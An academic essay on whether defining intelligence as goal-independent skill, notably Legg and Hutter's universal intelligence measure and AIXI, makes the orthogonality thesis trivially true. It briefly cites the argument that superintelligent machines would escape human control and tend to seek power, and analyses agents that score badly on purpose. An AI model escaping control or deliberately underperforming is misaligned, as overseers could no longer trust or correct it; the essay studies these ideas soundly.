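# Goal-independent definitions of intelligence and whether they make the orthogonality thesis true by definition

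## The orthogonality thesis and why the definition of intelligence matters

The orthogonality thesis holds that high intelligence does not commit an agent to any particular goal. A brilliant mind could care only about human welfare, and an equally brilliant one could care only about how many paperclips exist. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its standard wording in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012): "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal".

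A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake and not as a means to something else. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the moral philosopher Derek Parfit gives an example of a goal that is just a means. He imagines wanting to visit a library only to meet a librarian who works there. If a friend introduces them elsewhere, he loses nothing by not visiting the library.

Most of the interest in the thesis comes from arguments about advanced AI. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the usual argument with two premises. The first is that machines far more intelligent than people are a realistic prospect and would escape human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. Without the second premise, one could hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine would turn out decent on its own. But if "intelligence"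 already means something like skill at reaching goals of any kind, the thesis may be true by definition.

### Two axes

Bostrom asks readers to picture a graph with intelligence along one axis and final goals along the other, so that every point is a possible agent. Müller and Cannon illustrate this with chess computers, which differ enormously in strength but all have the same goal, so they vary only along the intelligence axis. A program exactly as strong as a given chess computer that used its strength to get itself checkmated would differ from it only along the goal axis.

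Bostrom's thesis uses "orthogonal" in the sense it has in statistics and computer science, which the philosopher John Danaher points to in *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality* (2012). Two properties are orthogonal in this sense if each can vary independently of the other, whereas in geometry the word means "at right angles".

The graph is a simplification, and Müller and Cannon doubt that either intelligence or goals has only one dimension. This hardly matters for goals, since their order is unimportant, such as whether counting grains of sand comes before or after making paperclips. It matters more for intelligence, because the phrase "any level" of intelligence assumes that intelligence comes in levels. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) makes clear that *commensurability*, the idea that all forms of intelligence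 can be compared on one scale or a few, is a substantial assumption.

The words "more or less" also allow for exceptions. Bostrom accepts that a very unintelligent system might not have the memory for very complex motivations, and that a system may need some minimum of processing power before it makes sense to say it has goals. He also mentions that a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Others have since added similar exceptions. Danaher reasonably asks why, if low intelligence rules out some goals, high intelligence should not rule out others. Memory limits ease as a mind grows, so they do not by themselves imply limits on the goals of highly intelligent minds. But something else might exclude certain goals at that level, and some philosophers think that reason itself does.

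### Skill at planning, and what it leaves out

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". Means-ends reasoning is working out which steps lead to a given outcome. It does not include judging whether the outcome is worth having, so he avoids the word "rationality", which many philosophers use in a broader sense that also covers the choice of ends.

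His example of the difference comes from Parfit. A man cares a great deal about the quality of his future experiences, and cares equally about all parts of his future except Tuesdays. On a Tuesday, he minds pain as much as anyone would. But he never cares about pain on a *future* Tuesday, so he would choose a very painful operation next Tuesday over a much less painful one on Wednesday. Parfit specifies that this pattern of concern doesn't rest on a false belief. The man knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he himself will feel the pain, and that Tuesday is merely part of a conventional calendar.

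Parfit concludes that the man is irrational, because the fact that some agony will fall on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it. In a later interview with the journal Cogito (*An Interview with Derek Parfit*, 1995), he compares the case to the common habit of caring less about pain that is further in the future, and finds the Tuesday version more obviously arbitrary. He is arguing against an old view, associated with David Hume, that reason can criticise people's choice of means but never their ultimate ends. In *Parfit's Ethics*, Richard Yetter Chappell draws the lesson that if the Tuesday man is irrational, ends are open to rational evaluation too.

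Bostrom does not dispute any of this. He takes no stand on whether the man is irrational and asks readers to grant only that he need not be unintelligent. Someone with this quirk could forecast his own pain accurately, compare surgeons, and get the operation he wants on the day he wants it. Bostrom treats morality the same way. Even if there are objective moral facts, and anyone who fully understands them feels moved to act on them, an agent might plan flawlessly and lack whatever faculty it takes to understand them fully.

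Danaher called this reply a "dubious definitional game". He argued that if Parfit's example works at all, it works because people with great skill at prediction and planning could not keep up such an attitude towards their own future selves. He has a point about a man whose goal is to suffer as little as possible over his whole life, since scheduling his agony for Tuesdays would be bad planning. But the exception for Tuesdays is part of what Parfit's man cares about, and his plans serve that goal well. On Chappell's telling, he also knows that he will regret the choice and does not care about that either. Danaher's objection depends on the man lacking some skill of prediction or planning, and it is hard to name one.

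Danaher has a point, though, about how the reply works, since Bostrom answers a counterexample by specifying what he means by "intelligence". He chooses the thin meaning because he wants to know what different systems would do, and a system can fall short of every standard of good sense and still be very powerful. That is a good reason to have the thin concept, but it doesn't show that a thesis using the concept makes a substantive claim.

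### A guessing game

*Universal Intelligence*, by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), presents a formal measure of intelligence that adds up an agent's success over a vast range of situations. Its "Two Coins Game" is a small case in which "good at achieving goals" has an exact meaning. In each round, someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses whether none, one or two will show heads. A right guess wins both coins, and a wrong guess wins nothing.

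The player is the *agent*, which in this literature means a rule that gives the next action, or a probability for each action, after any history of play. The *environment* receives the agent's actions and returns an observation and a *reward*, a number that measures how good the agent's situation is. Here the environment is the apparatus that tosses the coins and pays out, the observation is how many heads came up, and the reward is 1 or 0 dollars.

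Suppose a player wins a dollar for correctly guessing how many heads two coins will show. With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, so always guessing one earns 50 cents a round on average. Always guessing none, or always guessing two, earns 25 cents, and guessing at random earns about 33. If each coin instead lands heads nine times in ten, two heads turn up in 81 rounds out of 100 and a single head in only 18, so always guessing one does badly. A player who keeps count will notice and switch to two, which earns more than guessing one whenever each coin lands heads more than two times in three. Doing well in one game may come from luck or from a rule that happens to fit, which is why Legg and Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals "in a wide range of environments".

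A tester cannot explain the aim of a game to a dog or a simple program but can reward it for the right behaviour, so the reward takes the place of an instruction. Legg and Hutter take the agent's goal to be getting as much reward as possible.

A player might instead have the final goal of guessing wrong as often as possible. With fair coins, he does best by always saying "none" (or always "two"), which makes him wrong in three rounds out of four on average. He also earns an average of 25 cents a round, half of what the best money-maker earns. Whether he is a good player depends on whether we judge him by his own goal or by the one built into the payouts.

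### True by definition

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* (2003) illustrates the difference between analytic and synthetic sentences with "Pediatricians are doctors" and "Pediatricians are rich". The first is analytic, or true by definition, so anyone who knows what the words mean can see that it is true. The second is synthetic because its truth or falsity depends on facts about pediatricians. Some philosophers, above all W. V. O. Quine, have doubted that the distinction is real, but the doubt is less pressing when an author has just announced what he will mean by a word, as Bostrom does with "intelligence".

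A theory made true by definition becomes trivial, as Parfit shows with the theory he calls Psychological Egoism. It holds that people who knew the facts and thought clearly would most want whatever is best for themselves. Someone who knowingly gives up his own interests for the sake of duty seems to be a counterexample. A defender can reply that such a person cannot have been thinking clearly. If that is now part of what "clearly" means, no possible case can count against the theory, which makes it trivial. Parfit thinks it is then not worth discussing.

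According to the orthogonality thesis, for each goal there could be a highly intelligent agent that has it. Unlike "all bachelors are unmarried", this is a claim about what could exist. The definition of "bachelor" doesn't rule out any height, but there could not be a bachelor thirty metres tall, because human bones and hearts could not support a body that size. Similarly, a definition of intelligence that doesn't rule out a goal does not show that a highly intelligent agent with that goal is possible.

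Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* takes the thesis to claim that the space of possible minds contains at least one agent with the required combination of intelligence and goal. Some particular designs may still be unable to take on particular goals. Yudkowsky says outright that he means this as a claim about reality, not one made true by a sly definition. Stuart Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* likewise restates the thesis as a claim about which agents "can exist", and distinguishes agents that could exist in theory from those people could build. Bostrom's own version is relatively modest, claiming that most combinations are logically possible. He adds that this does not make it easy in practice to give a superintelligent machine whatever goal one likes.

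Claims about likelihood cannot be settled by definition. We would have to count cases to find out whether most highly intelligent machines have decent goals, just as we would to find out whether most bachelors rent. Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, considers the idea that learning about morality and learning about everything else depend on each other, so that a superintelligence would very probably, though not necessarily, have good goals. He notes that this is strictly compatible with the orthogonality thesis, even if it goes against its spirit. The claim that machines tend to seek power is also about likelihood. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) treats it as a claim about a "default tendency" among agents with most possible final goals, and uses the orthogonality thesis only for the point that intelligence *guarantees* no particular final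 goal.

People who reject the thesis are often thinking about likelihood, or at least their evidence bears mainly on it. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) dismisses the paperclip story as highly unrealistic, arguing that evolved intelligence is full of values from the start because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. That may well be right about organisms, but it would refute the existence claim only if no other kind of intelligence were possible, or if no other kind could have goals so remote from survival.

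### What is left to claim

Suppose, then, that "intelligent" just means "good at achieving goals, whatever they are". Is there anything left for the thesis to claim?

The orthogonality thesis can seem true by definition. Dung says that it presupposes an instrumental understanding of intelligence, as the ability to attain arbitrary goals, and that this ability places no constraint on what the goals are. On that understanding, saying that intelligence and goals are independent seems only to restate the definition. Müller and Cannon likewise accept the thesis for instrumental intelligence, but they doubt it for the general intelligence that people have, which includes the ability to reflect on one's goals and revise them. Armstrong admits that some readers will find the thesis too obvious to need defending.

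Yet Dung also says that to undermine the thesis, one would have to show that certain final goals are a precondition for having, or learning, certain problem-solving abilities. A critic could accept the thin definition and still believe this. For example, he might think that nothing becomes good at science unless it wants knowledge for its own sake. He would probably be wrong, but he would not be misusing the word "intelligence".

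Which of these reactions is right may depend on the definition of intelligence, because "good at achieving goals" does not specify whose goals count. The definitions in the literature fall into three families. An assigned-goal definition scores an agent by its success at goals that a tester sets, as Legg and Hutter's does through reward. An own-goal definition scores an agent by its success at the goal it actually has. Müller and Cannon quote one from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, on which an entity is intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve what it wants. A capacity definition scores an agent's abilities, or what it could do if it tried, without naming any goal. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) gives a recent example, a measure of the computational capacity that makes it possible to achieve goals.

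The contrary coin-guesser fares differently under each. Judged by the payouts, he is a poor player, at 25 cents a round. Judged by his own goal, he is as good as anyone could be. Judged by what he could do, he is as good as the player who always guesses "one", since he has to know the same odds to avoid winning.

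## The Legg–Hutter measure of universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter score the contrary coin-guesser by the payouts it receives. Their measure, universal intelligence, does the same for every game a computer could run and combines each agent's results into a single number.

### From 70 definitions to one

*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists some 70 definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. Alfred Binet, who devised the first modern intelligence test, thought the fundamental faculty of intelligence was judgement, or good sense. W. V. Bingham defined intelligence as the ability to solve new problems, and E. G. Boring defined it as whatever intelligence tests measure.

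Legg and Hutter look for what the definitions share. Most describe an agent that interacts with an environment, and connect its intelligence with success at some objective. The definitions also stress learning and adapting, which implies that the agent does not know in advance what it will face. Legg and Hutter combine these features by defining intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

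Looking for common features leaves out unusual ones, some of which bear on orthogonality. Stoddard, one of the psychologists on the list, includes "social value" among the marks of intelligent activity. Howard Gardner counts only solving problems or making products that some culture values. On Stoddard's definition, a highly capable planner that cared only about paperclips might not be intelligent. Legg and Hutter admit that it is hard to call any definition objectively correct. They defend theirs as concise, precise and general. Those are good reasons to use it, but they do not show that Stoddard was wrong about what "intelligence" means.

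Other definitions list abilities. For example, 52 experts signed a statement that intelligence involves reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly and learning quickly, among other things. Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as the effect of such abilities. An agent that cannot plan will do badly wherever planning is needed, so its results already reflect that inability. An alien or a machine might also get good results from abilities that people lack.

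### Success in one environment

Legg and Hutter write π for the agent and μ for the environment, and call each exchange between them a cycle. Each is a rule that gives probabilities, the agent for its next action and the environment for the next observation and reward. The definition doesn't depend on the agent's inner workings, so the agent could be a learning program, a program that prints the digits of some number whatever happens, or a person pressing keys.

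The goal of maximizing reward is ambiguous until we say how much early reward matters compared with late reward. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per cycle. Another experiments for 80 cycles, earning an average of only 0.2 per cycle, and then earns 1.0 in every cycle. After 100 cycles the quick agent has about 90 and the experimenter has 36. The experimenter catches up after 640 cycles and is ahead from then on.

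The standard remedy is discounting, which multiplies the value of a reward by a constant factor below 1 for each cycle of delay. With a factor of 0.95, a reward of 0.7 ten cycles away counts as about 0.42, and the agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 cycles ahead. Any fixed factor creates a horizon like this, and some tasks will always need a longer one. For example, looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. Legg and Hutter also wanted a single definition of intelligence, and each choice of factor would give a different one.

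So Legg and Hutter drop the discount factor and admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. An environment might give a reward of up to 1/2 in the first cycle, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third, and so on. How an environment spreads its rewards over time then determines how much early success matters there. The *value* V(μ, π) is the expected total reward of agent π in environment μ, and it always lies between 0 and 1. Some later work, such as Leike and Hutter's *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), returns to discounting but scales the result so that it still runs from 0 to 1.

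### Every computable environment

Legg and Hutter see flexibility as a defining feature of intelligence, so they want the class of environments to be as large as possible. If somebody changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him in 1997, would be useless until its engineers had reworked it.

The measure cannot include every conceivable probability rule, because there are uncountably many, so most have no finite description and no computer could run them. Most would also have little structure for an agent to learn. Legg and Hutter therefore include exactly the environments whose probabilities a computer program can calculate (and whose total reward stays within 1). These environments can still behave randomly. For example, a very short program can state the odds of fair coin tosses, even though no program can predict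 the outcomes.

They argue that this restriction is minor, because no known law of physics is uncomputable in this sense. Even if somebody discovered one, computable approximations would still describe our universe very accurately in a huge range of situations. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter, notes that the class of computable environments includes ones that contain other intelligent beings, and tasks that require cooperating with them.

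Most of these environments are nothing like any situation that a person or a useful machine will ever face. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge the objection that an average over all computable worlds may not be the right guide to usefulness in the actual world.

### Why simple environments count for more

An ordinary average does not work for infinitely many environments, because equal positive weights would add up to infinity. Some environments must therefore count for more than others, and Legg and Hutter base the weights on Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data.

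Legg and Hutter point out that intelligence tests already rely on Occam's razor. A test might ask for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8, and expect the answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k is 1, 2, 3 and 4, but then it gives 58. The four given numbers don't rule out 58, but it would be marked wrong.

Following Occam's razor sometimes leads to disaster. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" A player gets the note only by saying yes. By the thirteenth note any sensible player says yes, but the man has secretly decided to shoot anyone who says yes to that one. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter still call yes the intelligent answer, given what the player knows. Their measure includes environments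 with traps like this, but tends to give them less weight because describing a trap at one arbitrary point generally requires a longer program.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) treats the measure as a conscientious attempt at a definition but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Legg and Hutter's argument does have a gap, because Occam's razor is advice about what to believe when the evidence doesn't settle the question, whereas they use it to decide which successes count most. Someone could follow that advice and still think that success in complex environments is better evidence of intelligence. Favoring simple hypotheses works well on average under simplicity-based weights, but that is because the weights were chosen to favor simple environments.

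Legg and Hutter define simplicity precisely using *Kolmogorov complexity*, written K. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a fixed universal computer, the *reference machine*. A string of a trillion zeros is long but simple, since a short loop will print it. If the string instead records a trillion coin tosses, almost certainly no program much shorter than the string will print it. Legg and Hutter number all the computable environments and define an environment's complexity as the complexity of its number.

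An environment μ then gets the weight 2^(−K(μ)), so each extra bit of complexity halves the weight. This is the chance of producing the environment's shortest program by tossing a coin for each bit. A given five-bit program, for example, would come up one time in 32. In the programming languages that Legg and Hutter allow, no complete program is the beginning of another, so these chances cannot add up to more than 1. The weights therefore form a *universal prior*, which gives every environment a positive weight and has a total of at most 1.

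The choice of reference machine matters a great deal because it affects the weights. The "No Free Lunch" theorem concerns averages that weight every problem equally, so it does not apply to this measure, which weights them unequally.

### The formula

The universal intelligence of an agent π, written with the Greek letter upsilon, is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(μ, π)

where the sum runs over every environment μ in the class. To calculate it, one would take the agent's expected reward in each environment, multiply it by that environment's weight, and add up the results.

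Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits and therefore weights of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. A generalist earns 0.6 in each. A specialist earns 0.1 in the two simpler environments but masters the most complex one.

| Agent | V at 2 bits (weight 1/4) | V at 3 bits (weight 1/8) | V at 5 bits (weight 1/32) | Υ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.244 |
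| Specialist | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.069 |

The specialist's perfect result adds only 1/32, or about 0.031, to its score, while the generalist gets 0.075 from the three-bit environment alone. An agent that performed perfectly in all three environments would score about 0.406.

The measure rewards breadth only indirectly. An agent that earned 1.0 in the simplest environment and nothing in the other two would score 0.25, slightly more than the generalist. The formula gives low scores to specialists in complicated games, but specialists in simple ones can score well. The full sum includes infinitely many other environments that can offset this, and how far a single simple one can dominate depends on the reference machine.

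### Complex is not the same as difficult

Legg and Hutter weight environments by complexity rather than difficulty, although people often describe intelligence as the ability to deal with difficult problems. They illustrate the difference with a very complex environment that has a rich set of relationships between what the agent does and what it observes, but pays the maximum reward no matter what the agent does. Predicting the next observation there would be very hard, but even an agent that does nothing would get the maximum reward.

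A problem is difficult, in their sense, if its simplest good solution is complex. A simple environment can be difficult in this sense or in others. For example, a short program could output an enormous number and reward the agent only for finding its prime factors.

Legg and Hutter weight environments by complexity because their argument relies on Occam's razor. An agent does not know which environment it is in and has to judge which hypotheses about it are likely. The razor favours simple hypotheses about the environment as a whole, rather than environments that happen to have simple winning strategies. If the weights are meant to reward agents for using the razor correctly, they have to be based on the complexity of the environment.

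The environment that always gives reward adds the same amount to every agent's score, so it doesn't affect comparisons between agents, but it does put even a useless agent above zero. As Leike and Hutter note, the class also contains an environment that never gives reward, so no agent can reach 1. A score of, say, 0.3 means little until we know what other agents score on the same scale.

### Ranking some agents

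To check whether the formula agrees with ordinary judgement, Legg and Hutter work through a series of agents, starting with one that acts at random. It cannot exploit even simple patterns, so its score is low, though not zero. They call it the least intelligent agent apart from those that try to do badly. An agent that tried to avoid reward would score even lower. Leike and Hutter show that scoring as low as possible is exactly as hard as scoring as high as possible, because swapping high and low rewards turns one task into the other.

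Deep Blue also scores very low. It gets high reward in the chess environment, but that environment has a small weight because the rules of chess take many bits to write down. Outside chess, it misses even trivial patterns. Legg and Hutter told the magazine The World of Intelligence (2005) that this fits their view of intelligence as a strong ability to adapt.

Legg and Hutter place a basic learner above both. It keeps a table of the rewards that have followed each action after each observation. Nine times out of ten it takes the action with the best record, and otherwise it acts at random. Many environments have some regularity that this method can pick up, including many of the simple ones, which the measure weights most heavily.

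Legg and Hutter describe a simple game where it matters that the basic learner doesn't remember its previous action. The agent can go up or down, and gets a reward whenever its action differs from the one before. The best strategy is to alternate, but a learner that only compares the past rewards for "up" and "down" will never discover it. An agent whose table covers the last two cycles can, so Legg and Hutter rank it higher.

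Foresight can also increase an agent's reward. In their example, an agent at the bottom of a playground slide can rest for a small reward or climb for none. If it climbs, it slides down in the next cycle and gets a much larger reward. One climb and slide earns more than five times as much as resting for the same two cycles. Agents that consider only the next reward stay at the bottom, apart from occasional random climbs. An agent that adds up its estimates of the next two rewards will learn to climb.

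The order is what one would expect, but Legg and Hutter argue for it informally and do not prove it. A longer memory does not always help, because the agent has more situations to learn about and sees each one less often. Slower learning could matter in their alternating game, where the reward in cycle k is 1/2^k. Less than a thousandth of the total reward is left after ten cycles, and almost none is left by the time an agent has learned to alternate. Other environments spread their rewards over many more cycles, which gives the better learner time to collect more reward. How much better it does overall depends on how much weight those environments have.

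Legg and Hutter do not know where humans would rank on their measure. People would do well in very simple environments, but much of the brain is specialised for processing information from human senses. They wonder whether some learning algorithms might score higher.

### AIXI

AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter defined before he and Legg proposed the measure, ranks highest. It initially gives each environment μ a weight of 2^(−K(μ)), its estimate of how likely it is to be in that environment. After each cycle it adjusts these estimates to fit what has happened. It then takes the action with the highest expected reward, calculated over every possible continuation.

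No agent can score higher than AIXI. An agent's Υ is like its expected reward when an environment μ is drawn with probability 2^(−K(μ)) and the agent isn't told which one it is in. AIXI maximizes this expected reward because it knows the exact probabilities and makes perfect use of its observations. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states as a theorem that an agent has the maximum Legg–Hutter score if and only if it is optimal for the weighted mixture of environments.

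Legg and Hutter derived Υ from an earlier ordering of agents that Hutter had constructed to reflect the equations for AIXI, so AIXI's place at the top is not independent evidence that the measure captures intelligence.

AIXI is also not the best agent in every environment. Suppose that one environment gives all its reward if the agent's first action is "left", and a more complex one gives all its reward if it is "right". No agent can get the reward in both. If these were the only two environments, AIXI would go left, and an agent that went right would do better in the more complex one. Genewein and colleagues claim only that no other agent has a higher expected reward *on the weighted average*.

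In 2007, Legg and Hutter also made a stronger claim, that AIXI's performance converges to the optimum in any environment where this is possible for a general agent. They took this as evidence that agents with very high Υ are extremely powerful. Hutter himself later corrected the claim with Leike, reporting that in some computable environments AIXI does not become optimal, even in the long run. AIXI explores only as long as it expects exploring to increase its reward, so it can settle into a mediocre routine and never discover better options. With an unlucky choice of reference machine, this can happen even in quite ordinary problems. AIXI still has the highest possible Υ on its own reference machine, but that is a weaker guarantee than the 2007 paper suggested.

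### A definition and not a test

No program can calculate Υ, because it depends on the complexity K of each environment, which is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Any program we find that produces the environment gives an upper limit on K, but there is no general way to know that it is the shortest, because we can't always tell whether a shorter program will ever finish. AIXI is uncomputable too.

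Legg and Hutter accept this because they are defining intelligence, not proposing a test for it. They compare their definition to the mathematical definition of a random sequence as one without any significant regularity. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity, so in practice people run a batch of tests. But defining randomness as passing those tests would be a mistake, since someone could design a patterned sequence that passed them all. They likewise think we should keep the ideal definition of intelligence and try to find better tests for it.

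Legg and Veness (2011) built such a test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. They generated random programs in a language with eight symbols, treated each program as an environment, and averaged the agents' rewards. Random sampling produces short programs more often, so the average needs no separate weighting. They also ran each program with its rewards reversed, which gives an agent that acts at random a score of zero.

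In trials of 100,000 cycles, the agents ranked in the expected order. The random agent came last. Above it was an agent that tracks the average reward for each action and ignores its observations, then three increasingly sophisticated versions of a standard learning method, and finally MC-AIXI, a program that approximates AIXI. In shorter trials MC-AIXI no longer came first, while the other agents kept the same order. Legg and Veness think that its complex model of the world is slow to learn, which supports the worry about larger memories. They also did not use the rule that an environment's total reward must stay below 1. Their trials had a fixed length and counted every cycle equally, which gives slow learners a better chance than they would have in environments that give most of their reward early.

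The test shows that something close to the measure can rank simple programs sensibly. It provides much less evidence about powerful agents, where the measure would be most interesting. Genewein and colleagues still use the score to describe a continuum from human-level AI to AIXI, but they say their use of it is "not literal".

### Only behaviour counts

The formula refers to an agent only through its actions, so two agents that always act alike have the same intelligence, whatever is going on inside them. The philosopher Ned Block raised a well-known objection to judging minds by behavior alone. He was discussing the Turing test, which a machine passes if human judges cannot tell from a typed conversation whether they are talking to a person. Block imagined a machine that passes by looking up each reply in a gigantic table. Such a machine seems to have no intelligence of its own, even though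 it behaves just like something intelligent.

Legg and Hutter admit that the objection applies to their measure as much as to the Turing test, but they do not care whether an agent that succeeds in a huge range of environments uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table. They argue similarly that if understanding or consciousness affects performance in some well-defined environment, the score already reflects it, and that otherwise it is irrelevant to building powerful machines.

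Leike and Hutter prove that a finite look-up table can score as close to AIXI as one likes on this measure, by copying AIXI's actions for long enough and then repeating any single action forever. If each reward counts 5 per cent less than the one before, rewards after the ninetieth cycle carry less than 1 per cent of the total weight, so a table that covers 90 cycles scores within 0.01 of AIXI. Even if the environment could send only two signals, the table would need about 10^27 entries, and since AIXI is uncomputable, there is no general procedure for filling them in.

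If intelligence depends on how an agent arrives at its actions, Block's objection succeeds and the measure does not measure intelligence. One could fix this by also requiring the agent to represent what it knows in compressed form, as David Dowe proposed for the Turing test. Legg and Hutter's reply works if the aim is to measure how capable a system is. Bostrom chose a thin concept of intelligence for a similar reason.

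Because the measure depends only on behaviour, it also cannot distinguish a player who understands the game from one who does not if they act the same way. In the coin game, a player who always says "none" because he does not understand the odds earns exactly as much as the contrary player, who understands them perfectly, so both get the same score.

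## Where the goal sits in the measure

Legg and Hutter built one goal, collecting reward, into the scoring of Υ and left all the others to the environments. The formula looks independent of goals because it has no term for one. It contains only an agent, a set of environments, their weights and the reward that the agent collects.

### A fixed goal and a flexible one

An agent needs a goal before it can show an ability to achieve goals. Legg and Hutter consider building the goal into the agent, but this would limit each agent to one goal. They use a reward signal instead. The agent always tries to get as much reward as possible, so "in a sense its goal is fixed".

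They do not find this very limiting, because an environment can reward anything, such as winning a game or solving a puzzle, and the agent has to find out what. They compare this to training an animal. In a narrow sense a dog always wants more treats, but in a broader sense its goal is whatever trick the trainer is currently rewarding.

The phrase "its goal" is a little misleading, though, because the fixed goal is part of the scoring, and the agent may not share it. Υ scores every possible rule for choosing actions as if the agent wanted reward, even a rule that prints the digits of some number whatever happens.

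The goals that vary are all in the environments. Genewein and colleagues split an environment into its dynamics (how the world changes and what the agent perceives) and a reward function, which assigns a number to what happens. The measure then covers all computable environments with all computable reward functions. For example, if the dynamics are the rules of chess and a particular opponent, one environment rewards the agent for giving checkmate, another for being checkmated, and a third for leaving its rooks in the corners. The sum includes all three, but they may not count equally, because the weights depend on the complexity of the whole environment, including its reward function. Goals that take longer to describe therefore tend to count for less.

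So Υ leaves out no goal that a computer could check. But Leike and Hutter also write an agent's Υ as its expected reward in one single environment, a weighted mixture of all the others. In *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence*, Alexander, Du and colleagues (2023) prove that, under some weak technical conditions, any measure that averages performance across environments is, up to a constant factor, performance in one particular environment. Success at every computable task is then the same quantity as success at collecting reward in one very complicated world, and under that second description it is hard to call the measure goal-free.

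### A separate goal system

Legg and Hutter discuss where the reward comes from when they answer an objection to their requirement that the total reward from an environment never exceed 1. This limit is reasonable for a game like chess, but it seems odd to impose it when the environment is the whole universe.

They concede more than the objection requires. They write that, strictly speaking, reward is an interpretation of the state of the environment, and reward for particular agents is not built into the universe. People make this interpretation internally, as when they feel pain on touching something hot, so perhaps reward should be part of the agent. But an agent with complete control over its own reward could give itself the maximum all the time, which would make the framework meaningless. They suggest the human equivalent might be taking drugs.

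Legg and Hutter say that "a more accurate framework" would have an agent, an environment and a separate goal system that interprets the state of the environment and rewards the agent. The limit on total reward would then apply to the goal system rather than to the universe. They fold the goal system into the environment because that is sufficient for their purposes and the limit is easy to implement there, for example by discounting.

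The simplification does not change any scores, because the agent receives the same observations and rewards whether they come from one source or two. But it obscures whose goal system produces the rewards. When a trainer hands out treats, the goal system is the trainer's, but when someone burns a hand, it is that person's own. Scoring people by their own goal systems would give an own-goal definition. Drawing the goal system as a third box does not show which one we mean. Either way, Υ uses every computable reward function, whatever the agent itself is trying to do.

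### Two buttons

A small game shows how much this matters. In each cycle the agent presses button A or button B. One button gives a reward of 2^(−k) in cycle k, so 1/2 in the first cycle, 1/4 in the second, and so on. The other gives no reward. The rewarding button is equally likely to be A or B and stays the same throughout the game. Button B also shows a symbol whenever the agent presses it, whether or not it gives a reward. Pressing the rewarding button in every cycle would give a total reward of 1.

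A reward seeker can't know at first which button gives reward, so suppose it tries A. If A gives reward, it keeps pressing A and gets a total of 1. If not, it misses the first 1/2, then switches to B and gets the remaining 1/2. Its average is 0.75, the highest any agent can get, because the first press is always a guess. An agent that presses at random averages 0.5.

An agent that only wants to see the symbol presses B every time. It earns 1 if B pays and 0 if it doesn't, so it also averages 0.5.

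Finally, a reward minimiser aims for as little reward as possible. It also tries A first. If A gives a reward, the agent gets 1/2, then switches to B and gets nothing more. If A gives no reward, it stays with A and gets nothing. Its average reward is 0.25, the lowest any agent can get.

The reward seeker scores below 1 only because it has to find out which button gives the reward. Legg and Hutter mention this problem in connection with animals. Testing with rewards mixes up solving a task with learning what the task is, so the results have to be interpreted carefully. The button game is trivial once the agent knows which button to press, and an agent that knew this from the start would score 1 without being any cleverer.

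The symbol seeker's result is more awkward for the measure. It sees the symbol in every cycle, so it achieves its own goal perfectly, yet scores the same as an agent pressing at random. In explaining why an agent needs a goal, Legg and Hutter allow that an agent without one might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but they say such intelligence would be unobservable and of no practical consequence. The symbol seeker has a goal, and anyone watching the buttons could see it succeed, so this argument does not apply to it.

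Choosing B every time takes little skill, but we could make the symbol as hard to reach as we like, for example by hiding it behind a maze or a mathematical problem, and leave the reward unrelated to it. An agent that solved the problem would still average no better than one that pressed buttons at random.

### Doing badly on purpose

The reward minimiser and the reward seeker begin with the same press and learn from it which button gives the reward. Each then uses that knowledge perfectly in every later cycle. They differ only in which button they aim to press. If skill means working out how an environment behaves and acting on it, they are equally skilled, but the seeker gets the best possible score and the minimiser gets the worst.

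Leike and Hutter showed that, in general, scoring very low is as hard as scoring very high. Suppose we reversed the signal in the button game, so that the agent read 2^(−k) whenever it pressed the dud button and 0 whenever it pressed the paying one. The minimiser would then stay on A if A paid and switch if it didn't, and it would collect 0.75 of real reward on average.

The agent with the lowest possible score has been called AIXI's "twin sister". It minimises expected reward over the same weighted mixture of environments. If Υ is a scale of intelligence, the twin sister is the least intelligent agent possible, even though it must predict and plan as well as AIXI to get that score.

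Tests for people have the same feature. Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, imagine someone who answers every question wrong on a true-false IQ test, which is as hard as answering every question right. With 20 questions, a random guesser would get them all wrong about once in a million attempts, so we might reasonably suspect that the person knew the right answers and chose the wrong ones on purpose. They quote Socrates, who argues in Plato's *Lesser Hippias* that an ignorant person trying to lie would often tell the truth by accident, while a wise one could lie consistently.

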